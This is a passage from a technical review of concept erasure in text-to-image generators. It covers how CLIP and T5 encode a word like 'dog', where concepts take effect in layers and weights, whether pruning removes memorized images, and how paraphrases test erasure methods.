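Some of the distance seems to reflect wording. "Cat" is 0.419 from "dog" and "domestic cat" is 0.598, although both usually mean the same animal. Short everyday words tend to be close to "dog", while rarer words and longer phrases are often farther away. "Raccoon dog" is the second most distant phrase on the list, even though it contains the word "dog".

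All the phrases overlap heavily with "dog". Even "dhole", the most distant, has a cosine similarity of 0.72 with it. Under the UCE formula with nothing retained, an edit would give "cat" 91% of the change it gives "dog", but would give "hound" only 84%. These percentages are rough at best, because Xue and colleagues compared only one vector per phrase.

A sphere is also only the simplest kind of region. A flat boundary could probably separate all 30 phrases, but that would not show that "dog" has a usable region, because a flat boundary can almost always separate 30 points in 768 dimensions, however they are labeled. Researchers would need to fit a boundary to some phrases and test it on others.

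A word's nearest neighbors include both synonyms and sibling concepts even before the encoder processes context. Each encoder starts from a table with one fixed vector per token, and *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) examines these tables in CLIP and in Gemma, a Google language model. Neighbors by cosine similarity made more sense than neighbors by Euclidean distance, which suggests that meaning lies mainly in a vector's direction. The cosine neighbors of "apple" included "apples", "fruit" and "pear". Someone erasing apples from an image generator would want to remove "apples" but keep "pear".

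### How much random noise a prompt tolerates

In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested how an image generator responds to altered text embeddings. They added increasing proportions of random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "a photo of church" and "a photo of cassette player", then used Stable Diffusion to generate images from them. An image classifier labeled the images. The table gives the percentage of images for which the correct label was the classifier's first guess or among its top five.

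| Noise ratio | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church, top five | 100 | 100 | 91 | 54 | 4 | 2 |
| Church, first guess | 86 | 80 | 75 | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| Cassette player, top five | 97 | 100 | 74 | 37 | 8 | 0 |
| Cassette player, first guess | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The test used an unedited model, so the figures measure the width of the region in which an ordinary generator draws a church. They do not show that churches survive an erasure. The region is fairly wide, since most pictures still contain a recognizable church at a ratio of 0.3. The cassette player results are weaker evidence because the classifier's first guess was right for only 5% of the pictures even without noise. The top-five figures for the cassette player may partly count similar-looking devices.

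Pham and colleagues conclude that an edit fitted to one keyword may miss nearby variants. But random noise is a poor substitute for a paraphrase. An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.x contains 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, and in that many dimensions random noise is almost at right angles to any given direction. Typically only about 1/243 of its length lies along the direction from "church" to "castle". The region could therefore be much narrower in the directions that change the meaning than it is for noise, as the abrupt switch from spaniel to collie in Bui and colleagues' blending experiment suggests.

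The same geometry means that noise has little effect on some edits. Under the UCE formula with nothing retained, adding noise of the same magnitude as the target's 768-number vector typically changes the target's share of the edit by about 4%, so a noisy "church" would still receive almost the full replacement. A paraphrase differs systematically from the target, and its share can be much smaller.

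### Where a word's meaning ends up in the sequence

The words after a name can carry its meaning, as can the end marker and the padding. In "a dog on a beach", CLIP's vectors for "on" and "beach" can both contain information about the dog.

Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the prompt "a man without glasses", which usually produces glasses. The glasses remained when the researchers zeroed only the vector for "glasses", and also when they zeroed only the vectors for the end marker and padding. Zeroing all of these vectors removed the glasses, and an object detector's average confidence that glasses were present fell from 0.819 to 0.084 over 1,000 images.

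The same operation worked less well on longer prompts, leaving average scores of 0.393, 0.455 and 0.427 when 8, 16 or 32 words of description were added after "glasses". Li and colleagues attribute this to information about glasses in the vectors for the added words, which CLIP's one-way flow would produce. Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CE-SDWV*, describe the same problem in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the generator could still recover a concept from the other vectors after they removed the word's own. Neutralizing only the vector at the target's name therefore leaves much of the information in place, even when the prompt uses that name.

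The padding is highly repetitive. Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills unused positions with copies of the end marker, so in a four-word prompt the end marker and its copies take up 72 of the 77 positions. In a sample of 100 images, Li and colleagues rebuilt these vectors from about eight independent directions and got almost the same pictures. When they replaced the word vectors of 50 prompts with end and padding vectors, the score for how well the images fit the prompts fell only from 0.82 to 0.77.

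Kim and No found that padding plays an even larger role in prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training image. They zeroed different parts of the embedding for 458 such prompts and compared the new images with the originals, using a copy-detection score that is higher for closer matches. The score was 0.42 after zeroing the words and 0.07 after zeroing the padding. Zeroing only the first end marker had little effect (0.95), presumably because so many near-copies of it remained.

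The memorized prompts are unusual, each tied to one particular picture. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, zeroing 70% of the padding lowered the score for fit only from 0.35 to 0.34, so the remaining vectors were enough. An editor can't use the result for memorized prompts to estimate how much of "dog" is in the padding of an ordinary prompt.

In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about padding in other systems. They generated 5,000 images for each of several versions of the embedding, replacing either the words or the padding with vectors from an empty prompt. In Stable Diffusion 2, XL and 3 and in FLUX, all with frozen encoders, the words alone worked as well as the full sequence. Images generated from the padding alone matched the prompt about as poorly as images generated from no prompt.

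The choice of padding token explains part of the disagreement. According to Kim and No, Stable Diffusion 2.1 no longer fills empty positions with the end marker and reproduces training images much less often. Toker and colleagues didn't test version 1.4, but they agree that the end marker itself matters. Stable Diffusion 2 scored 0.31 for fit to the prompt when given only the end marker's vector and 0.33 when given all the vectors. Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.30 and 0.34. CLIP computes this score, so the score may favor images of whatever CLIP's end vector captures best. Even so, in systems built on CLIP, the end vector clearly preserves much of a prompt's content after someone deletes the target's name.

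In *AsemConsist*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) found that only the OpenCLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 3.5 produces padding with substantial information about the prompt. One direction dominated the padding from CLIP and T5, and they interpret this direction as unrelated to the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses the same CLIP encoder. Near-copies of one informative end vector would also produce a single dominant direction, so its presence alone doesn't show that the padding lacks information about the prompt.

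The newer generators FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 update the text vectors while the picture forms, so padding that starts out nearly empty can pick up content. Toker and colleagues replaced FLUX's word vectors with empty ones before every attention layer and left the padding alone. The resulting images had a similarity of 0.72 to those from the full prompt, compared with 0.46 for an empty prompt. An edit that acts only on the positions of the target's name in later layers could miss information stored in the padding.

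T5 seems to keep more of a name's meaning in the name's own tokens than CLIP does. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with a version of FLUX, which gets its sequence of text vectors from T5. They encoded 1,053 prompts, kept the vector of one token at a time, replaced the others with padding, and asked a vision-language model whether the resulting picture showed the word or phrase that the token belonged to. In 89% of cases, at least one token was enough. For example, the tokenizer splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican.

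They then checked whether a word's vector also produced other things from the same prompt. It did so in 10.65% of 15,950 pairs of words or phrases. The vector for "dog" in "a green dog" produced nothing visibly green, but the vector for "pool" in "a pool by a table" produced a pool table. Deleting the name's vectors should therefore remove more of a concept from T5's output than from CLIP's, though in roughly one pair in nine the other word's vector still carries some of it.

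This local arrangement could make descriptions harder to erase. If the words of "the animal that chases the mail carrier" stay mostly separate, no single vector has to resemble "dog", and the generator may have to combine their meanings. An edit fitted to the vector for "dog" would then have little effect on the description. Kaplan and colleagues tested only words and fixed expressions, so this remains a prediction.

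### Directions, sums and word order

Many editing methods would be easier to justify if each concept had its own direction in embedding space. One could then take the difference between the embeddings of "dog" and an empty prompt, and subtract it from the embedding of any prompt that mentions a dog. The idea comes from older word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". In *Semantic Surgery*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that CLIP has this structure, and they use the cosine between a prompt's embedding and such a direction to estimate whether the prompt contains the concept.

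Li and colleagues collected the vectors for "glasses", the end marker and the padding in one matrix and split it into independent directions, ordered by strength. Removing the two strongest directions removed the glasses from the picture, while removing the 70 weakest left them in place. The information about glasses is therefore concentrated in very few directions, but these also carry information about the rest of the prompt, and deleting them sometimes changed other parts of the picture. This is evidence that the embedding is compressible, but not that "glasses" has its own direction.

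The evidence would be stronger if each prompt's embedding could be decomposed into a sum of a few labeled concepts, and if this also worked on new prompts. Toker and colleagues mention earlier work that decomposed CLIP's image representations into characteristics described in words, but that work concerns CLIP's image encoder, and the generator receives its vectors from the text encoder.

A purely additive embedding would also have a serious weakness. If each word contributed a fixed vector $v$, then

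$$v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{cube}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{sphere}}$$

would stand for both "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere". The closer an encoder comes to a simple sum, the less it can record about which color belongs to which object, or who chases whom. CLIP's loss makes such a shortcut attractive. The full sequence can preserve more than the end vector does, because it still has separate vectors in a particular order, so a generator might recover relations that the summary loses.

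According to *oboro* (2025), which introduces an image generator that uses T5, T5 interprets spatial relations such as "a red cube on top of a blue sphere" more accurately than CLIP. The two encoders' training tasks make this plausible, but *oboro* presents it as background, not as a test result.

Failures in finished pictures are weaker evidence about CLIP than they seem, because the generator may cause them. For example, the generator may draw glasses for "a man without glasses" because it has learned to associate "man" with glasses, rather than because the encoder drops the word "without". Li and colleagues found that many training pictures of men show glasses that the captions don't mention. DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5, also drew glasses for this prompt, and in Stable Diffusion the detector's average score was only 0.122 for "a face without glasses", although the construction is the same.

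T5 doesn't always resolve what belongs to what, either. Kaplan and colleagues found that "bats fly around a baseball stadium" could produce images of baseball bats. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared which parts of an image attend to CLIP's and T5's vectors in the Stable Diffusion 3 family. Attention to CLIP's vectors was usually confined to particular regions, while attention to T5's spread further. With "blue sky", it sometimes extended to the ocean, which is also blue.

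Treating a prompt as a sum of word vectors is probably good enough for a word like "dog", which contributes something similar to most prompts. It is much less convincing for descriptions whose meaning depends on grammar. The sum would be the same for "the animal that dogs chase", which suggests a cat, and "the animal that chases dogs", which does not. Poor handling of word order may therefore protect an erasure of "cat" by accident, because the first description never becomes a clear request for a cat. An encoder that captures the grammar could allow such a paraphrase to recover the erased concept where CLIP would not.

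### Which encoders the evidence covers

Most of the measurements that bear directly on erasure come from CLIP.

| Finding | Study | Text encoders tested |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" is closer to "dog" than "guide dog" is | Xue and colleagues | CLIP |
| The generator still draws a church after moderate random noise | Pham and colleagues | CLIP |
| Deleting a word's own vector leaves the object in the picture | Li and colleagues, Tu and colleagues | CLIP |
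| Padding largely determines copies of training images | Kim and No | CLIP |
| Neighbors by direction include both variants and siblings | *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* | CLIP and Gemma |
| Padding from frozen encoders adds little to the picture | Toker and colleagues | CLIP, OpenCLIP and T5 |
| "A man without glasses" produces glasses | Li and colleagues | CLIP and T5 |
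| One or two vectors usually carry a name | Kaplan and colleagues | CLIP, T5 and Gemma |

The distance and noise results shouldn't be applied to T5, because its training gives sentence distances no particular meaning. The finding about names is the broadest, since Kaplan and colleagues report that it also held in SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, and in SANA, which uses Gemma. They found some differences due to the one-way flow of information between tokens and CLIP's end marker.

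None of these studies examined Qwen3-VL or the Mistral model in FLUX.2 as a text encoder. Like CLIP, such language models normally pass information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the words after "dog" can still pick up its meaning. But their original training doesn't require an end vector to match an image, so there is less reason to expect one position to summarize the whole prompt. Toker and colleagues found meaningful padding in a system whose developers had trained its LLaMA encoder together with the generator. As they reduced the strength of that extra training, the generator used fewer padding positions. A frozen language model may therefore leave more of the target's meaning in the words themselves.

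## Experiments that locate a concept in layers and weights

Localization is the claim that a small set of weights produces a given concept, such as every dog an image generator draws. If this were true, an editor could delete those weights, and it would hardly matter which of the text encoder's many vectors for a dog reached the generator. Experiments on several systems support one version of the claim, that the words of a prompt take effect in a few layers. There is much less evidence that a few weights contain what the system draws, and the most thorough test, on training images that Stable Diffusion had memorized, found evidence against it.

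### Corrupting a word and restoring one layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing, a method from research on language models, to Stable Diffusion. It takes three runs of one prompt, such as "a photo of a dog on a beach":

1. In the clean run, the system draws the prompt normally, and the researchers record the output of each layer.
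2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vector for "dog" before the text encoder processes it, and the dog disappears.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace one layer's output with the recorded one. If the layer is in the generator, they do this at every denoising step.

If the dog comes back, the layer is a causal site, because its output was enough to restore the dog despite the damaged word. Basu and colleagues measured restoration with CLIP-Score, the similarity that CLIP computes between a picture and a caption. To decide how high a score counted as restored, they first had people judge restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute.

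The researchers tested 70 layers of the generator on about 1,300 captions covering objects, styles, colors and actions. Causal sites were spread throughout the generator, were densest in its later part, and differed between attributes. Restoring the first self-attention layer, where parts of the image exchange information, brought back styles but not objects, colors or actions. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle of the generator brought back only actions. Most sites were in components such as self-attention and convolutional layers, outside the cross-attention matrices that UCE rewrites.

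The CLIP text encoder gave a much simpler result. For every attribute, a repair restored the picture only in the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). This doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP stores its information about Van Gogh there. Later positions draw on earlier ones at every layer, so a repair in the first layer also corrects what the following layers pass on. A repair in a middle layer comes after the damage has spread to the end marker and the padding.

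Basu and colleagues' editing method, Diff-QuickFix, rewrites this layer's output matrix with a least-squares calculation like UCE's, so that the last token of the target's name produces what the anchor's last token used to produce. An edit takes less than a second. Editing the first self-attention layer reduced the pictures' similarity to the target about as much as ESD did, while editing any of the other eleven had almost no effect on the pictures. When the researchers removed 50 artists at once, the average CLIP-Score between the pictures and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

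The example prompts for these removals name the target, as in "a cat perched atop a bookshelf", so they are evidence that the name was removed. The first layer also seems a poor place to catch descriptions of the target, because CLIP has barely begun to combine words there and nothing in "the pet that purrs" would yet resemble "cat".

### Newer encoders without a single site

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, again found the single site in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in Stable Diffusion XL or in DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5. They concluded that such a site arises only when a system uses a CLIP encoder by itself. In the generators, only about 5% of Stable Diffusion XL's layers were causal sites, and DeepFloyd had no strong ones.

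The result for Stable Diffusion XL may be partly due to the method. That system has two text encoders, so restoring one layer in one of them leaves the other's output damaged. In T5, damage to one word can spread to the words on both sides of it, and restoring a single position may come too late to undo this. Both effects could occur even if knowledge of dogs is not stored differently in these encoders.

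### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

Basu and colleagues then developed LocoGen, which locates a concept without damaging anything. Normally every cross-attention layer receives the same embedding $c$. LocoGen gives a few adjacent layers a second embedding $c'$, from a prompt without the concept, while the rest still receive $c$. To locate Van Gogh's style, for example, most layers receive the embedding of "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and the chosen ones receive that of "a painting". If the house loses the style, the chosen layers control that style.

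A generator with $M$ cross-attention layers has $M - m + 1$ groups of $m$ neighboring layers. The researchers tried every group and looked for the smallest $m$ at which a group changed the CLIP-Score enough. The table lists the first layer of each group they found. "Facts" here means who holds an office, such as head of state.

| System | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
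| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | depends on the prompt | 6 for "The British Monarch", 12 for "The President of the United States" |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each group has two of 16 layers. In Stable Diffusion XL, it has three to five of 70. (The paper's appendix numbers key and value matrices separately, so the layer numbers may not match those in other studies.)

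Five people then compared 132 pairs of pictures made with and without the swap and rated the change from 1 to 5. Overall, 92.58% of the ratings were 2 or higher. Only 37.5% of the ratings for style were 4 or 5, compared with 62.2% for objects and 86.7% for facts. So withholding an artist's name from the chosen layers often weakened the style without removing it.

DeepFloyd is the hardest case for editing because it has no "style layers" to find once and reuse. If the words for two heads of state take effect six layers apart, two prompts for the same person might also take effect in different layers, and an edit to the layers found with one prompt could miss the other. This is a guess, since the published examples compare different people and different painters.

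### Where text takes effect and where the picture comes from

Causal tracing suggested that cross-attention layers hardly matter, while LocoGen found that a few of them control a whole attribute. These results can both be right because the interventions differ. When tracing restores one cross-attention layer, all the others still receive the damaged word, so the repair adds little. Restoring a self-attention or convolutional layer copies in features of the clean picture, which earlier layers and denoising steps have already shaped, so many layers can restore the object that the word named. LocoGen withholds the words from a few cross-attention layers, without copying in image features, and finds the layers where the picture depends on receiving them.

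LocoGen therefore finds where text takes effect, without changing any weights, but the knowledge of how to draw the concept may be elsewhere. If withholding "Van Gogh" from layers 8 and 9 removes the style, then information about the style normally enters the image features there, but later layers alone may turn it into brushstrokes. ESD's results on cars suggest the same, since layers outside cross-attention produced the features of a car even when the prompt didn't mention one. A further test from the 2023 study also supports this. When the researchers added noise to the entire text embedding, restoring certain single layers in the generator still brought back a picture close to the original, so the generator hardly needed the text once it had the right image features.

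Basu and colleagues also edited the layers that LocoGen found. Their method, LocoEdit, applies UCE's calculation, without retained concepts, to those layers alone. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this amounts to placing one fixed linear map in front of two cross-attention layers, while the other fourteen receive the original vectors. Choosing the right layers can make an edit smaller and cleaner. In some of the paper's examples, the local edit produced correct pictures when editing every layer did not. But the choice of layers doesn't increase the share of the edit that a paraphrase receives.

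The researchers also silenced individual outputs of the key and value matrices in the chosen layers. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 outputs weakened the styles of several painters and somewhat reduced picture quality. The researchers took this as a sign that a style can depend on a few neurons. These outputs are again part of how the text influences the picture, so the result provides little information about the weights that produce the picture itself.

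LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd, where the edited model produced meaningless pictures. Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to editing only the subject's last token, because T5 also spreads information to other positions. Kaplan and colleagues' "pelican" example suggests that such an edit could also miss the token that carries a word's meaning, which in T5 isn't always the word's last.

### Localization in diffusion transformers

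Newer generators such as FLUX are diffusion transformers, built from many similar attention blocks. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) examines FLUX and two others: PixArt-α, which receives T5 vectors through cross-attention, and SANA, which uses a small language model as its encoder.

Their method starts by measuring how much the name's tokens add to the picture in each block. For text token $j$ and image position $i$, the contribution is

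$$\Big\lVert \sum_{h} \mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j} W^{h}_{o} \Big\rVert ,$$

where $h$ runs over the block's attention heads, $\mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, $v^{h}_{j}$ is the token's value vector and $W^{h}_{o}$ is the head's output matrix. A token needs both a high weight and a large value to score well. The researchers average over positions, prompts and random starts, and rank the blocks.

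They use a swap like LocoGen's to test whether the high-contribution blocks matter, since a high contribution alone wouldn't prove it. They give the $K$ blocks with the highest contribution a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", in place of one that names Batman. In FLUX, where the text vectors change from block to block, they run both prompts and copy the neutral run's text vectors into the chosen blocks. Then they use a vision-language model to check whether the named thing is still in the picture.

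The swap worked on all three systems, but the number of blocks it needed varied widely. The important blocks formed a narrow band in SANA and were more scattered in PixArt-α. In PixArt-α, swapping the prompt in four blocks removed about 80% of the artists' styles, but removing Picasso's took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. In FLUX, the swap removed famous characters, landmarks and celebrities much more readily than animals.

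The result for animals is the most relevant to erasing a concept like "dog". Zarei and colleagues interpret it as a sign that FLUX encodes animals more diffusely. It could also arise partly because the rest of the prompt may suggest which animal is meant, and because FLUX's other blocks still receive the animal's name. Either way, retraining only the top few blocks would work better for erasing a cartoon character than for erasing a dog.

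The method also ranks blocks using the tokens of the concept's name. A paraphrase such as "the animal that chases the mail carrier" has none of those tokens, so its meaning may enter the picture through other blocks. Zarei and colleagues report that fine-tuning only the chosen blocks preserves unrelated content better than fine-tuning all of them. That is a good reason to localize, but it doesn't address paraphrases.

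### Memorized images as a test of storage

It is hard to tell whether a generator still contains a concept such as "dog", because the concept has no exact boundary. A memorized training image, which the generator reproduces almost exactly, is easier to check. A copy detector can compare the output with the original, as in Kim and No's padding experiments.

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues argued in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) that a tiny part of the generator is responsible for copying memorized images. They applied Wanda, a method that scores each weight by its size times the strength of the input it receives, to the second layer of the generator's feed-forward blocks. They selected the weights whose scores were in the top 1% for memorized captions and higher than for an empty prompt. They did this with ten different sets of ten captions.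 Each set picked out less than 1% of the weights, and the selections overlapped heavily. Pruning those weights, which means setting them to zero, stopped the copying.

The overlapping weights may belong to a mechanism that all memorized captions trigger. If they stored the images, the overlap would be odd, because different images would share the same storage. Chavhan and colleagues mention one possible mechanism, in which these captions change the generator's prediction far more strongly than usual. Pruning such a mechanism would stop the captions from reproducing the images but leave the images in the model.

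Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Finding Dori*. Several of them had developed NeMo, a rival method that prunes unusually active neurons in the value layers of cross-attention if they affect the copying. They used 500 captions of images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorized. Their main results cover the 112 captions whose images the model reproduces almost exactly, because for the other 388 it reproduces only parts, such as a background. An image counted as reproduced if at least one of ten attempts scored above 0.7 on the copy detector.

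With the original captions, pruning reduced the share of images that the model still reproduced from 0.98 to 0.20 with NeMo and to 0.00 with Wanda. The researchers then searched numerically for other embeddings that would produce the same images, using at most 50 steps per image. With these embeddings, the share rose to 0.99 for NeMo and 0.72 for Wanda.

| Generator | Share reproduced from the captions | Share reproduced after the search |
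|---|---|---|
| NeMo pruning | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Wanda pruning, 1% of weights | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Wanda pruning, 10% of weights | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ESD | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Full fine-tuning against the search | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Unedited, images it had not memorized | 0.00 | at most 0.02 |

The result depends on the control in the last row. An embedding contains more than three times as many numbers as a compressed picture, so a long enough search can make the generator produce almost anything. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed this with 100 ordinary photographs, all of which the unedited model reproduced after 1,000 steps. But the photographs took about 500 steps to pass the threshold, while pictures the model had generated took about 200 and memorized images around ten. A search limited to 50 steps therefore mostly recovers pictures already in the model.

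Of the two pruning methods, NeMo failed more badly. After NeMo, one step of the search brought back 73% of the images. After Wanda, one step brought back 2% and 25 steps about half, which suggests that Wanda damaged some of what produces the images. Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda nearly stopped the search, but the FID on general captions rose from 16.86 to 37.34, a large loss of quality. After five rounds of repeating NeMo on each new set of embeddings, the search still recovered 99% of the images.

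The researchers repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 32 images. The search recovered all of them after NeMo and 53% after Wanda. They could not extend the test much further because other public models have no comparable list of known memorized images.

### Different inputs for the same picture

Kowalczuk and colleagues also looked for localization in the embeddings that trigger an image, the activations these embeddings cause and the weights that the pruning methods select.

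One hundred searches for one memorized image started from 100 random points in embedding space. All succeeded within 50 steps, and the embeddings they found were even farther apart than the starting points. Another 100 searches, starting from the embeddings of unrelated captions, also succeeded. The embeddings that trigger the image are not confined to a neighborhood around the original caption, so an edit that protects only that neighborhood will miss most of them.

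However, most of the embeddings stayed close to where they started, so their spread largely reflects the random starting points. The 100 small shifts could still share a component, such as one direction that produces the image when added to any starting point. The triggers would then be localized in direction, though not in position. Comparing the shifts with each other would test this.

At the first denoising step, the activations from 100 embeddings for the same image differed from each other about as much as those from 100 captions for different images. This is largely expected in the value layers that NeMo examines, because they apply a fixed matrix to the text vectors, and widely scattered inputs usually give scattered outputs. In layers that work directly on image features, captions for different images produced clearly larger differences than embeddings for one image, and the gap was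 larger in deeper layers. The activations from different embeddings for one image therefore seem to converge partway through the generator.

The selected weights are harder to interpret. For pairs of embeddings that produce the same image, the researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of weights selected for both by the number selected for either. With Wanda, agreement stayed below 0.6 in most layers. With NeMo, it was above 0.8 in every layer except the first, but it was 1 in three of the seven layers only because NeMo had selected no weights there. Agreement was about the same for pairs of captions describing different images.

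Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of weights holds an image. Still, an agreement near 0.6 is far above the roughly 0.005 expected from two random selections of 1% of the weights. Wanda repeatedly finds many of the same weights, but it also finds them for other images, as Chavhan and colleagues had already reported. This fits a shared copying mechanism better than separate storage for each picture, and it explains why pruning these weights stops the captions from reproducing the pictures without removing the pictures from the model.

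### Repair by retraining every weight

The fix that worked best was to retrain the whole generator instead of trying to find the right weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained it on embeddings that their search had found, with similar but not identical pictures as the new targets, and mixed in ordinary images to maintain quality. After five passes, the search could reproduce only 2% of the memorized images, and the FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. The retraining took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the search could still reproduce 6% after the same retraining.

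Editing the generator alone mostly eliminated images of the concept, even though the text encoder still produced the same vectors for every caption.

However, the number depends on how thorough the search is. When the researchers doubled the search to 100 steps and started from random points, the repaired model reproduced 29% of the images. Some of these may be false alarms, since 100 steps also reproduced 8% of the images that the unedited model had never memorized, but that can't explain most of them. Training against longer searches reduced the 29% to 5%. The repair seems to make the images harder to reach, but it is less clear whether it removes them completely.

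Retraining through LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, failed even after 50 passes. Kowalczuk and colleagues take this as further evidence that memorization is spread throughout the model. The LoRA result is weaker evidence than the pruning results, because LoRA may have failed due to its limited capacity, and the success of retraining every weight doesn't mean that every weight needed to change.

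### From single images to concepts

Kowalczuk and colleagues distinguish removing one memorized picture of a car, after which the model should still draw cars, from removing cars altogether. They don't claim that "dog" must be even harder to remove than one photograph of a dog. In their view the two tasks need different methods, so the failure of ESD and Concept Ablation in the table shows that these methods can't delete individual images, a task they weren't designed for.

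There are reasons to expect concepts to be at least as spread out. A generator learns "dog" from a vast number of pictures in different poses and settings, and a dog's fur and legs resemble those of other animals. Pruning enough weights with Wanda to block the memorized images also made pictures for paraphrases of their captions much worse, which suggests that the same weights served ordinary concepts too. The FLUX results on animals are also consistent with this.

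Memorized images are easy to recover because the model was typically trained on many copies of the same picture, and a tiny change to almost any embedding can make the model generate it. An erased concept may not be as easy to recover.

The control would also have to change. After 50 steps, the generated pictures still did not pass as copies of photographs the model had not memorized, but they had come to resemble those photographs in content. If the test were only whether a dog is visible, many such pictures would pass, so the search could appear to recover a dog when it had only pushed the generator into drawing something doglike. Success would be evidence that the edited generator retained some knowledge of dogs only if the search worked much faster on it than on a generator that had never learned them.

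The search also uses embeddings that typed text may be unable to produce. Kowalczuk and colleagues found no relation between their embeddings and natural prompts, and when they searched over typed text instead, they found nothing that brought back an image after pruning. By the first section's definitions, the pruned models fail generator removal, but this experiment doesn't show that they fail prompt removal. A frozen encoder can output only the vectors that it computes from text, and these may not include any of the embeddings that still bring back an image.

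To apply Concept Ablation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to reword the memorized captions. For seven captions, they could find no valid rewording that avoided triggering the image. This suggests that ordinary paraphrases, which anyone could type, can also make the unedited model produce those images.

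## Tests with synonyms and descriptions that avoid the name

The most direct test of prompt removal is to ask an edited generator for a dog without using the word "dog" and count how many of the images contain one. For everyday objects, edits that nearly eliminate the object when the prompt names it usually work less well on synonyms, and even less well on descriptions. The size of these differences is harder to establish because the scores depend on who wrote the paraphrases, what the image classifier accepts, and how often the unedited generator drew the object from the same prompts.

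### Writing the paraphrases and scoring the pictures

*MACE* (2024), which introduced an erasure method of the same name, includes an early version of the test. The researchers chose three synonyms for each of ten object classes, generated 200 pictures per synonym with the prompt "a photo of [synonym]", and classified them with CLIP. Low accuracy meant that the erasure had spread beyond the name. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) repeats this test, with "jet", "aircraft" and "plane" in place of "airplane".

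Bui and colleagues collected candidate synonyms from ChatGPT, an online thesaurus and image searches, then tested each one on the unedited generator. They kept a synonym only if the classifier placed the target among its top five predictions for more than half of the pictures. For "church", they kept "chapel", "cathedral", "minster" and "basilica". The best synonym they found for "golf ball" was "golfing ball".

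Even after this filter, the classifier's first guess was the target for 78.0% of the pictures the unedited generator made from names, but 58.5% of those it made from synonyms. The fair comparison for an edited generator's score on synonyms is therefore the unedited generator's score on the same prompts. If an edited generator scored 40% on the synonyms, comparing that with 78.0% instead of 58.5% would make the edit look about twice as effective as it was.

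The filter also accepted some phrases that aren't synonyms. "Welsh springer spaniel" passed as a synonym of "English springer" because "English springer" was among the top five guesses for 72.5% of the Welsh springer spaniel pictures, although it was the first guess for only 2.5%. The two are different breeds, and someone erasing one may well want to keep the other.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) applies a stricter filter to its prompts, which ChatGPT wrote. It keeps a prompt only if the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws the concept in all five trial pictures. If the concept disappears after an edit, the edit is almost certainly the reason. But the filter also discards every description that produces the concept only some of the time.

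Classifiers are less reliable on pictures from edited generators. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, compared the labels from three classifiers with labels that people assigned by hand. It measured agreement as the number of object labels that the classifier and the people both gave, divided by the number that either gave. The best classifier scored 0.97 on pictures from the unedited generator but averaged 0.68 on pictures from three edited ones. CLIP's score fell from 0.97 to 0.51.

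Part of this drop may come from the prompts. The unedited pictures all came from prompts that named the object, while the edited ones also came from descriptions, which probably produce busier scenes. The measure also covers every object in the picture, so overlooking a handbag counts as much as overlooking the erased backpack. The result therefore doesn't give an error rate for the target, but it is a good reason not to trust differences of a few points.

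### Expressions that the editor did not list

Erasing some paraphrases of a concept might also erase paraphrases that the edit did not target. Xue and colleagues tested this with their method, CRCE. They built a dataset called CorefConcept by having a ChatGPT model write 15 related expressions to erase and 15 similar concepts to retain for each of 50 targets (20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities). For each target, they trained CRCE on ten of the expressions and ten of the retained concepts, and held out the other five of each for testing.

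CRCE extends ESD's loss. Let $y$ be the prediction that ESD trains the generator to make for the target's name $c$. Leaving out the noisy image and the time step, the new loss is

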